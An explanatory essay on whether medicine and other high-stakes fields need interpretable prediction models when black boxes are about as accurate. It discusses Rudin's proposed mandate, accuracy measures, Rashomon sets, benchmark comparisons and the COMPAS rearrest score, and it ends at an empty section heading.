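# Do high-stakes fields such as medicine need interpretable models when accuracy is similar?

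## What counts as an interpretable model, and when anyone needs one

A prediction model in medicine takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or an X-ray image, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of some event. Doctors have long used simple models, points scores that they can add up at the bedside. Machine learning, in which a program fits a model to past records, can produce these simple scores as well as models with millions of adjustable numbers, whose workings nobody can follow.

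Sometimes a simple model and a complicated one predict equally well, and a hospital has to choose which to use in deciding patients' treatment. A doctor can check the simple model's reasoning against the patient's case, but has only the answer and the past record of the complicated one. Some researchers think the hospital should always choose the simple model when accuracy is equal. Others think a good enough record makes checking the reasoning unnecessary, as it does for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

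### Basic terms

An **interpretable model** is one whose own form lets a person in the field follow how the inputs produce the output. Suppose a ward gives each new patient one point for being over 65, one for confusion and one for low blood pressure, and sends anyone with at least two points to intensive care. A nurse who has read that rule knows how the model makes each decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives no all-purpose definition, because what people can follow differs between fields. In Rudin's account, the designer has usually restricted the model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits a known fact about the subject, such as that risk never falls as a certain measurement rises.

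A **black box** is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. A deep neural network for reading X-rays is too complicated. The ward's three-item score would also be a black box if a company sold it without revealing the items. Publishing the items would fix that, but a published neural network would still be too complicated to follow.

A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For an image, this is often a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the output. For a lender's black box, it might be a simpler model that approximates the original, from which an analyst can see that people behind on their current credit are more likely to default.

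An explanation is **faithful** if it matches what the model computes. Rudin's example is a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race and still be wrong about how the black box reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it.

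Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because one that was would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. This argument seems right for a stand-in meant to replicate the whole model, but it is less convincing for narrower statements. For example, "This patient would have fallen below the threshold with normal blood pressure" can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by running the model again. Rudin regards such statements as insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they do not help a doctor adjust the estimate for factors the model does not include.

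Broader explanations are hard to check. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They use indirect tests instead, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Measuring accuracy

Whether two models are "equally accurate" depends on the measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as a case study, with test data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. A common recommendation is to perform more extensive surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or higher. This threshold divides the women as follows.

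| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk 10% or higher | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Estimated risk below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, more cancers are detected but more women without cancer have major surgery, so the choice is a medical judgement about which error is worse. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%.

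The **AUC** is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so given one woman with cancer and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the woman with cancer about nine times in ten.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration because it underestimated the risk on average. The women had 23% more cancers than its predicted risks added up to.

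A model can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If someone divided every ADNEX estimate by 100, the ranking would not change and the AUC would still be 0.91. But no woman's estimate would reach the 10% threshold, so the model would miss all 434 cancers.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients. The AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would have led to many more unnecessary treatments. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

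If an interpretable model matches a black box on AUC, that shows only that the two rank patients about equally well. Analysts can often fix poor calibration by rescaling a model's predicted risks to fit local data, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but they have to measure calibration first. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure.

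Even good figures on all of these measures do not settle whether a model is worth using. One way to approach that is net benefit, which counts the correctly flagged patients and subtracts the wrongly flagged ones at a discount that the threshold fixes. At 10% the discount is one ninth:

net benefit = 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 ≈ 0.44

Giving every woman the extensive operation, without using a model, would score about 0.43. ADNEX therefore offers a small gain at this threshold, despite its high AUC.

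### Several properties under one name

The word "interpretable" is at least as slippery as "accurate". Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, finds three distinct properties behind it:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, each number in the model and each step has a plain meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

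The ward's points score is simulatable and decomposable. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, is no longer simulatable once it has thousands of inputs, although each weight may still have a meaning. That meaning can change with the model's other inputs. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so the type of algorithm alone does not determine whether a model is interpretable.

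In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) conclude from similar examples that the line between readable models and black boxes depends on the reader. That is true of models between the extremes, but it seems a weak reason to drop the distinction, because they accept that anyone can follow some decision trees and that no human will have any intuition for some other models. Lipton also points out that human thinking has limits, which narrows the room for disagreement about how much calculation is reasonable.

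Lipton observes that people have none of the three properties, which supports the case for black boxes. Doctors give post-hoc explanations of their decisions, and these may not describe how they made them.

People also want interpretability for different reasons. Lipton's list includes trust, fairness, clues about causes, useful information for the decision-maker, and confidence that a model will work in new conditions. Reading a model helps with some of these more than others. If trust means only confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already justifies it, and reading the model adds nothing. Accuracy is not enough for fairness, because a good AUC gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate.

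People most easily misread a model when they try to infer causes from it. Carriero and colleagues simulated a population in which they set the causes of kidney disease. High blood pressure, older age and diabetes all led to the disease, smoking acted by raising blood pressure, and patients with diabetes took insulin. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and left the diabetes diagnosis out of the data. The model was well calibrated on new cases and had an AUC of 0.80. They then applied SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. SHAP ranked insulin as the strongest predictor and smoking as the weakest, and older age appeared to lower the risk.

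All three patterns were real features of the data. Insulin use was a proxy for diabetes, because the diagnosis was missing, and blood pressure already provided most of the information that smoking could add. The effect of age reversed because the data covered only people in hospital, where older patients are often present for other reasons. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of this explanation would harm patients, and rejecting the model because the effect of age looked wrong would mean discarding one that predicts well in hospitals.

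Carriero and colleagues argue that the same holds for models that are readable by design, since these also learn correlations. Their example shows that such misreadings can happen, but not how often. It also gives a reason to read models, because the odd result for age is a sign that the model may fail outside hospitals, which a test on hospital patients alone would not have revealed.

### When interpretability is unnecessary

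In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

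The aircraft example matters most for medicine because a collision is so serious that such a system can go without interpretation only because of its record. On this view, high stakes do not by themselves create a need for interpretability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, summarise the same passage as covering problems that are well known *and* have no strong consequences, such as mail sorting and film recommendations. If both conditions were required, rather than either one, every high-stakes system would need interpretation, however good its record.

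It is harder to decide when a problem is "sufficiently" well studied, and Doshi-Velez and Kim set no threshold. They attribute the need for explanation to an incomplete specification of the problem, which means that the formal goal leaves out something that matters and the resulting error has no known size. This differs from uncertainty that can be quantified, as when engineers calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is.

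One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients are likely to keep to the treatment. A test of cholesterol control would leave out adherence too, so the system could pass it easily. They describe similar gaps in safety, where nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and in ethics, where a notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program.

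This is probably the best general argument for reading models, because it points to gaps that ordinary testing misses. But Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. A trial that counted heart attacks among patients treated with the system's help would also expose the cholesterol problem, without anyone looking inside the model. But trials are slow and expensive, and they find only the harms that someone thought to measure.

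### Three separate questions

Arguments about interpretable models often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Checking whether accuracy is really similar requires comparing models on the same patients, using calibration as well as AUC, and making a serious attempt to build an interpretable model, which may take more than one try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, which means sorting cases into groups such as sick and healthy, they found no stable ranking, and the best method depended heavily on the dataset. An analyst who tries only one interpretable method and sees it do worse has therefore learned little about interpretable models in general.

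Experiments can also test whether reading the model adds anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend giving explanations to experts doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measuring whether they catch more errors. The relevant comparison is with what the same people would have found by testing the model without reading it.

The disagreement over whether to require interpretable models is partly about values and costs. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how a model affects medical decisions, because explanations can create misplaced trust or lead doctors to dismiss a sound model. Its criticism is of post-hoc explanations, though, so it leaves open what a hospital should do when an equally accurate readable model is available. Rudin's proposed mandate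 would rule out the black box in that case for certain high-stakes decisions. Similar accuracy and a demonstrated benefit from reading the model would strengthen the case for such a rule, but it would also have to be worth the cost of building and checking interpretable models. A requirement could make sense even where reading the model doesn't improve predictions, if the person affected by a decision is owed a reason for it.

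## The proposal to bar black boxes where an interpretable model is as accurate

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed the mandate because developers often build a black box and then add a post-hoc explanation to make it acceptable. Rudin thinks most of these developers did not need a black box.

### Rudin's argument

The proposal's most important premise is that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for structured data, meaning tables in which each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. Rudin reports that complicated models often do no better than much simpler ones on such data once an analyst has prepared it well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false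 assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences between algorithms. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly.

Rudin's argument has two more premises, that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to the model and that even a correct one may leave out what matters. A heat map shows which part of an image a network used, but not how the network used it. In Rudin's example, the heat map explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one explaining why it might show a transverse flute.

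Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside information. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient stopped taking a drug yesterday. If the model is a black box, the doctor has to guess whether its estimate already accounts for the drug. With a points score, the doctor can check this and adjust the estimate if it does not.

The last premise is that complicated procedures lead to human error. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting rearrest that uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). This seems to be more an argument against long forms than against black boxes, because an interpretable points score with 130 items would have the same problem, while a black box that took its inputs directly from electronic records would not.

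The philosopher Alex London defends using a black box without any explanation and trusting it because of its test results. The premises about explanations do not apply to a hospital that does this. To argue against the hospital's choice, Rudin has to rely mainly on the claims that the interpretable model is no less accurate and that doctors can combine it better with what they know. The claim about accuracy probably matters most, because if it is true, the hospital gives up little by choosing the interpretable model.

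### The mandate and the duty to report

Under the proposal, regulators could hold a company accountable for selling a black box if an equally accurate transparent model existed. Rudin suggests that such a sale could count as a form of false advertising. The proposal would bar at least commercial models for predicting rearrest, and possibly those for credit scoring. Rudin warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

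Rudin also proposes a weaker requirement, that any organisation introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth having, and developers would have to try interpretable methods at least once. Rudin thinks this might have a similar effect to the mandate.

The mandate would be hard to enforce because it is usually impossible to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. A company can only show that it searched and did not find one. The duty to report avoids this problem, but it leaves the search to the company, which has the same reason to tune the interpretable model badly as the researchers Rudin criticises. Rudin answers that a careless comparison would expose the company to criticism, but this seems likely to deter companies only if outsiders can get the data and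 repeat the comparison.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's technical argument uses the **Rashomon set**, which is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. The name comes from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. If L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error and θ is the margin, then

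Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best tree misclassifies 20% of patients and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The **Rashomon ratio** is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

Semenova and colleagues then consider a class of simple models inside a larger class of complicated ones. For example, point scores with a few whole-number weights are a special case of linear models, whose weights can be any numbers.

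1. Every good complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how far apart their outputs are.
2. Error changes smoothly, so two models at distance δ differ in error by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
3. The simple model nearest to f* therefore has an error of at most L(f*) + Kδ, which puts it in the Rashomon set if Kδ is no larger than θ.

A larger Rashomon set has room for more simple models. Semenova and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, it contains at least as many as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. (A ball here is a group of models that all lie within δ of a central one.)

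Semenova and colleagues also give a counting argument. Suppose there are 100,000 complicated models, 1% of them are good, and the simple models are a random 526 of them. The chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good. If only 0.1% of the complicated models are good, there must be about 5,000 simple models for the same confidence. They call this example artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. Models that a doctor can read might be concentrated in a region where none predicts well.

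Noise in the outcomes helps to explain why Rashomon sets are often large in medicine. Whether someone develops a disease within a year depends partly on events that no record contains, so patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this favours simple models:

- Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of patients to another.
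- Complicated models then fit accidents of the training sample, and do worse on new patients.
- The analyst notices this when checking the models on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class.
- In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

Noise in the outcomes brings models' error rates closer together. If a model has error e and chance flips a fraction ρ of the outcomes, its error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. When ρ is 20%, an error of 10% rises to 26% and an error of 15% rises to 29%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. Semenova and colleagues found the last step of their path on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. Large Rashomon sets also tend to arise when the groups to be told apart lie far from each other in the data, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having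 Many Good Models* (2024).

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems. Labels for photographs have little noise, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and complicated neural networks dominate such tasks. The argument therefore gives less reason to expect an accurate simple model for reading scans than for predicting who will need hospital care. Rudin's simple models include decision trees optimised by modern algorithms and **generalized additive models (GAMs)**, as well as linear models. A GAM adds up one curve per input, so an analyst can draw and edit each input's effect. In a GAM, risk can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model does not allow.

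The argument has several other limits:

- Analysts usually cannot check its conditions. Semenova and colleagues say that most are hard to verify for the variety of methods and data in use, and that the version concerning error on future patients depends on a set nobody can measure.
- "Simple" in the theorem means belonging to a smaller class of models. Nothing in the proof ensures that a nurse could follow the result.
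- A simple model may exist and still be very hard to find.
- The Rashomon set allows a loss of accuracy up to θ, and it is the analyst who chooses θ.

Semenova and colleagues found that when the Rashomon set is large, most algorithms perform about equally well. An analyst can therefore run several standard algorithms, which is easy, and treat similar performance as a sign that the harder search for an interpretable model is worthwhile.

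### Comparisons on real data

A well-known test came from lending. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main US consumer credit score, held a public challenge using data on home equity credit lines. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), and won a FICO prize. The model's AUC was about 0.80, and in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) the team reports that it lost no accuracy compared with a black box.

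Another entry, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), had only two rules with three conditions each. It was right for 72% of applicants, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. So an additive model could match the black boxes, but a very short rule set made about 20 more errors per 1,000 applicants. The FICO data also suited interpretable models well, because each of the 23 inputs had a clear meaning, and Rudin's team expected most algorithms to perform almost equally on such data.

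Broader comparisons give similar results for GAMs. A common type is the **explainable boosting machine (EBM)**, which can also include effects of pairs of inputs. It is usually compared with LightGBM and XGBoost, black-box models that combine many decision trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reported average AUCs on 24 real datasets of 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for EBMs, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBMs. A difference of 0.0014 would affect few decisions. However, the EBMs were large, scoring 2,278 on the study's measure of complexity, and the compact rule models that the study introduced had AUCs 0.006 to 0.014 lower than the leading models on average. A hospital that wants a model to fit on one page may therefore have to give up more accuracy than one that accepts a set of curves.

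Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a larger gap. Across 13 real datasets, four types of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM and 0.883 for a linear model. They say their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position. They also built predictors from post-hoc explanations alone, and the best, based on SHAP, reached 0.895. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown.

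This conclusion seems too favourable to the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the GAM and the black boxes to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Their explanations cannot convey interactions either, so they leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. Their GAM had no terms for pairs of inputs, which EBMs can include, so a better interpretable model might have narrowed the gap. Still, an analyst who stops at a plain GAM can lose accuracy, as the difference between 0.917 and 0.900 shows.

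The newest black boxes may be harder for interpretable models to match. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a wide range of tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the latest version of TabPFN outperformed all other models, including tuned and combined ones, on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares models that predict quantities such as prices, and found that EBMs were the best interpretable models and beat XGBoost, but that TabPFN ranked ahead of them, with an average rank of 1.63. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside TabPFN but describes understanding of its computations as very limited.

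These results weaken Rudin's claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, but it is unclear by how much, because ranks don't show how far apart the models are. A model could rank first on every dataset with an AUC only 0.001 higher than the next model's.

In studies using hospital and general practice records, sometimes the interpretable model is more accurate and sometimes the black box is. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained models on British general practice records from 570,125 patients to predict which elderly patients would have an emergency admission within a year. A logistic regression, a type of linear model, had an AUC of 0.733 on the test set, compared with 0.710 for a random forest (many decision trees combined) and 0.702 for a neural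 network designed to use the timing of events.

The regression was also better calibrated. Its calibration slope was 0.82 and the network's was 0.39, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean the predicted risks are too extreme. In the earlier cross-validation, which tests models on each part of the training data in turn, the network had scored slightly higher, at 0.712 against 0.705. The network's complexity probably brought no clear benefit.

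*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examines a points score that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to identify patients likely to fall. The researchers kept the score's form but chose better weights and added some data from patients' records, which raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91. XGBoost reached 0.94. The researchers estimate that the new weights would protect 35 more high-risk patients a week, so XGBoost's further gain of 0.03 might also matter to patients.

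But only 498 of about 54,000 hospital stays in this study included a fall, so the researchers mostly labelled patients as high risk if nurses had given them many intensive preventive measures. XGBoost was therefore better at predicting what nurses did, and may not be better at predicting falls. The points score was more robust than XGBoost when the researchers varied the definition of high risk.

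### When a difference is small enough

Whether two models count as similarly accurate depends on the consequences of their errors as well as the size of the difference. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. A black box with a sensitivity of 90% would detect 900 of the cases, and an interpretable model with a sensitivity of 88% would detect 880.

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
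|---|---|---|
| Sick people detected | 900 | 880 |
| Sick people missed | 100 | 120 |

The two points of sensitivity amount to 20 more missed patients. In a clinic that sees ten people with the disease each year, they would mean one more missed patient every five years.

False alarms may change the comparison. If doctors act on risks of 10% or higher, they accept nine false alarms to find one more case. Missing 20 patients is then as bad as raising 180 false alarms, which would affect less than 0.2% of the 99,000 healthy people. The interpretable model would therefore be better overall if its specificity were half a point higher. If the disease were usually fatal without early treatment, doctors would accept many more false alarms per case, and half a point would not be enough.

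A small test may also fail to detect a difference that matters. If a model detects the disease in 90 of 100 sick patients, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about six percentage points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss a two-point difference between models. A hospital that wants to apply Rudin's rule would do better to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy it will accept and run a test large enough to rule out a greater one, as researchers do when testing whether a new drug is no worse than an old one.

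Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, spelled out such harms for donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors are never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but they then pass over patients with higher priority.

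The researchers trained models to estimate the probability p that a kidney would be accepted within its first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 for needlessly taking an easily placed one out of it. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5p for moving it, so keeping it is better when p is above 2/3.

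Their interpretable system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. It decides a case only when the evidence is strong enough that uncertainty in p would not change the decision. It decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test cases, and XGBoost decided the rest. The table compares this combination with XGBoost alone, using counts calculated from the published error rates.

| | XGBoost alone | Interpretable system | Change |
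|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 80.2% | −1.3 points |
| Hard-to-place kidneys kept in sequence, out of 7,447 | about 1,661 | about 1,877 | +216 |
| Easily placed kidneys moved, out of 14,127 | about 2,331 | about 2,402 | +71 |
| Average cost per kidney | 0.131 | 0.143 | +9.1% |

Although many people would call 81.5% and 80.2% similar, the cost is 9.1% higher at the lower accuracy because most of the extra errors are of the more expensive kind. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that nobody had transplanted, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the interpretable system flagged 1,920. That is 159 fewer chances of a transplant, although flagging a kidney does not ensure that anyone will accept it.

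Pollack and colleagues think the loss is worth accepting because people can check the rules. They had an AI agent compare 113 rules with medical research, and it recommended reconsidering eight. Six of these involved donors with acute kidney injury. Coordinators have had trouble placing these donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that the injury need not shorten the life of the transplant. A model that copied past refusals would score well for accuracy here even if the refusals were mistaken. Readable rules let people look for such mistakes, which is a real advantage, but the audit was exploratory and doctors have not yet confirmed its recommendations.

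Interpretable and black-box models can also be combined. For the 79% of kidneys on which the tree and the rules confidently agreed, the average cost was 0.114, close to XGBoost's 0.108. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% on which only one of them was confident. Sending those cases to XGBoost or a person as well would probably remove much of the extra cost while keeping readable rules for most decisions.

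### Objections and Rudin's replies

Interpretable models can be expensive to build. Rudin describes the task as finding the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible model would take far too long, although newer algorithms can find the best points score within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, and called this an "interpretability tax". Experts also have to decide what would count as interpretable in their field.

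Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the time of analysts and computers. This is persuasive for a model that will affect thousands of patients, but less so for a small hospital that could buy a black box tomorrow. Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. The cost would be easier to bear if one institution built and published the model, but each hospital would still need to test it on its own patients.

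Companies also object that they would lose their trade secrets. A firm cannot easily charge for each prediction if customers can work out the score by hand. Rudin calls this a major obstacle that only policy can remove, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Academics and charities might also develop the models. Rudin adds that secrecy creates a conflict of responsibility, since the company profits from the model while someone else suffers from its mistakes. These are good reasons to pay for models differently, but Rudin does not say who would fund them or how much money it would take to replace commercial investment.

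Some defenders of secrecy say it prevents people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become a better borrower. This argument is weaker for inputs that people can misreport, such as how much they drink.

Another objection is that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Two models that are each right for 900 of 1,000 patients could disagree about up to 200 of them if their mistakes never overlap. Semenova and colleagues found that such disagreement tends to increase with noise, so the noisy conditions that make a simple model likely to exist also make the choice between models more arbitrary. A patient might receive treatment under one model and not under another, and the models' accuracy would not show which was right about that patient.

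Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, or add requirements, without losing accuracy, but she notes that some researchers in the field disagree. Equally accurate black boxes can also reach different results, and this is harder to notice, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them. But it does make an interpretable model's reasons less valuable. A patient who asks why the hospital refused a treatment can get a true account of how the model reached its result, even though another model, just as accurate and readable, would have recommended the treatment.

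## COMPAS and a three-rule model for predicting rearrest

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is Rudin's main example of a black box that courts could do without. American courts, prisons and parole boards use it to estimate whether someone will be arrested again and what kind of help they need. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells it. Researchers have compared COMPAS with a very simple model on the same defendants, and one prisoner's attempt to correct his score is documented in detail.

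### How COMPAS works

To use COMPAS, staff fill in a questionnaire of up to 137 items, partly from records and partly from the answers of the person being assessed. COMPAS combines the items into subscales, such as history of violence, and produces several scores from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending, in which each w is a weight that the company keeps secret:

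raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Because this has the form of an ordinary points score, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Northpointe replies that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. But Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the person being scored does not have this access.

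In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the score unlawfully counted his sex against him, but Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighted sex.

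Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his claims in 2016, stressing that the score was advisory and judges could discount it. It also required sentencing reports to warn that the company had kept the weights secret. That warning does not help a judge decide how much to discount the score. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. In Broward County, Florida, a man with no earlier crimes who was charged with kidnapping received a score of 1.

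### The three-rule model

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best short list of if-then rules for a set of records. From Broward County's records it produced this model:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
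3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest.

Suppose a defendant is a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences. The first rule does not apply to her, but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. If one of those offences was committed by someone else with the same name, she would have only one, no rule would apply and the model would no longer predict an arrest. She could work this out before her hearing. She could also see that the model predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Loomis wanted to challenge COMPAS for using sex in this way, but could not find out whether it did.

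CORELS minimises the share of training records that its rule list misclassifies, plus a penalty λ for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for the Broward data, so an extra rule had to prevent about 31 errors among the 6,217 training records. They trained the model ten times on different parts of the data. Seven of the lists had three rules, and the other three had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25.

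Checking every possible list would be slow. With about 122 candidate conditions, there are 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound:

- It builds lists one rule at a time and remembers the best complete list so far. Suppose that list has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of the records, so R is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350.
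- For each unfinished list, it adds the penalty for the existing rules to the share of records they have already misclassified. Later rules cannot undo these mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction. No list that starts this way can have an R below this sum.
- Suppose two rules have already misclassified 34.5% of the records. The sum is 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350, so CORELS discards every list that starts with those two rules.
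- Once it has explored or discarded every possible start, the best list it has found must be optimal.

According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on the Broward data. The proof covers only the training records and lists made from the candidate conditions, so a different list might do better on new defendants. Still, if an optimal rule list predicts badly, the analyst can rule out the search as the cause.

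### The accuracy comparison

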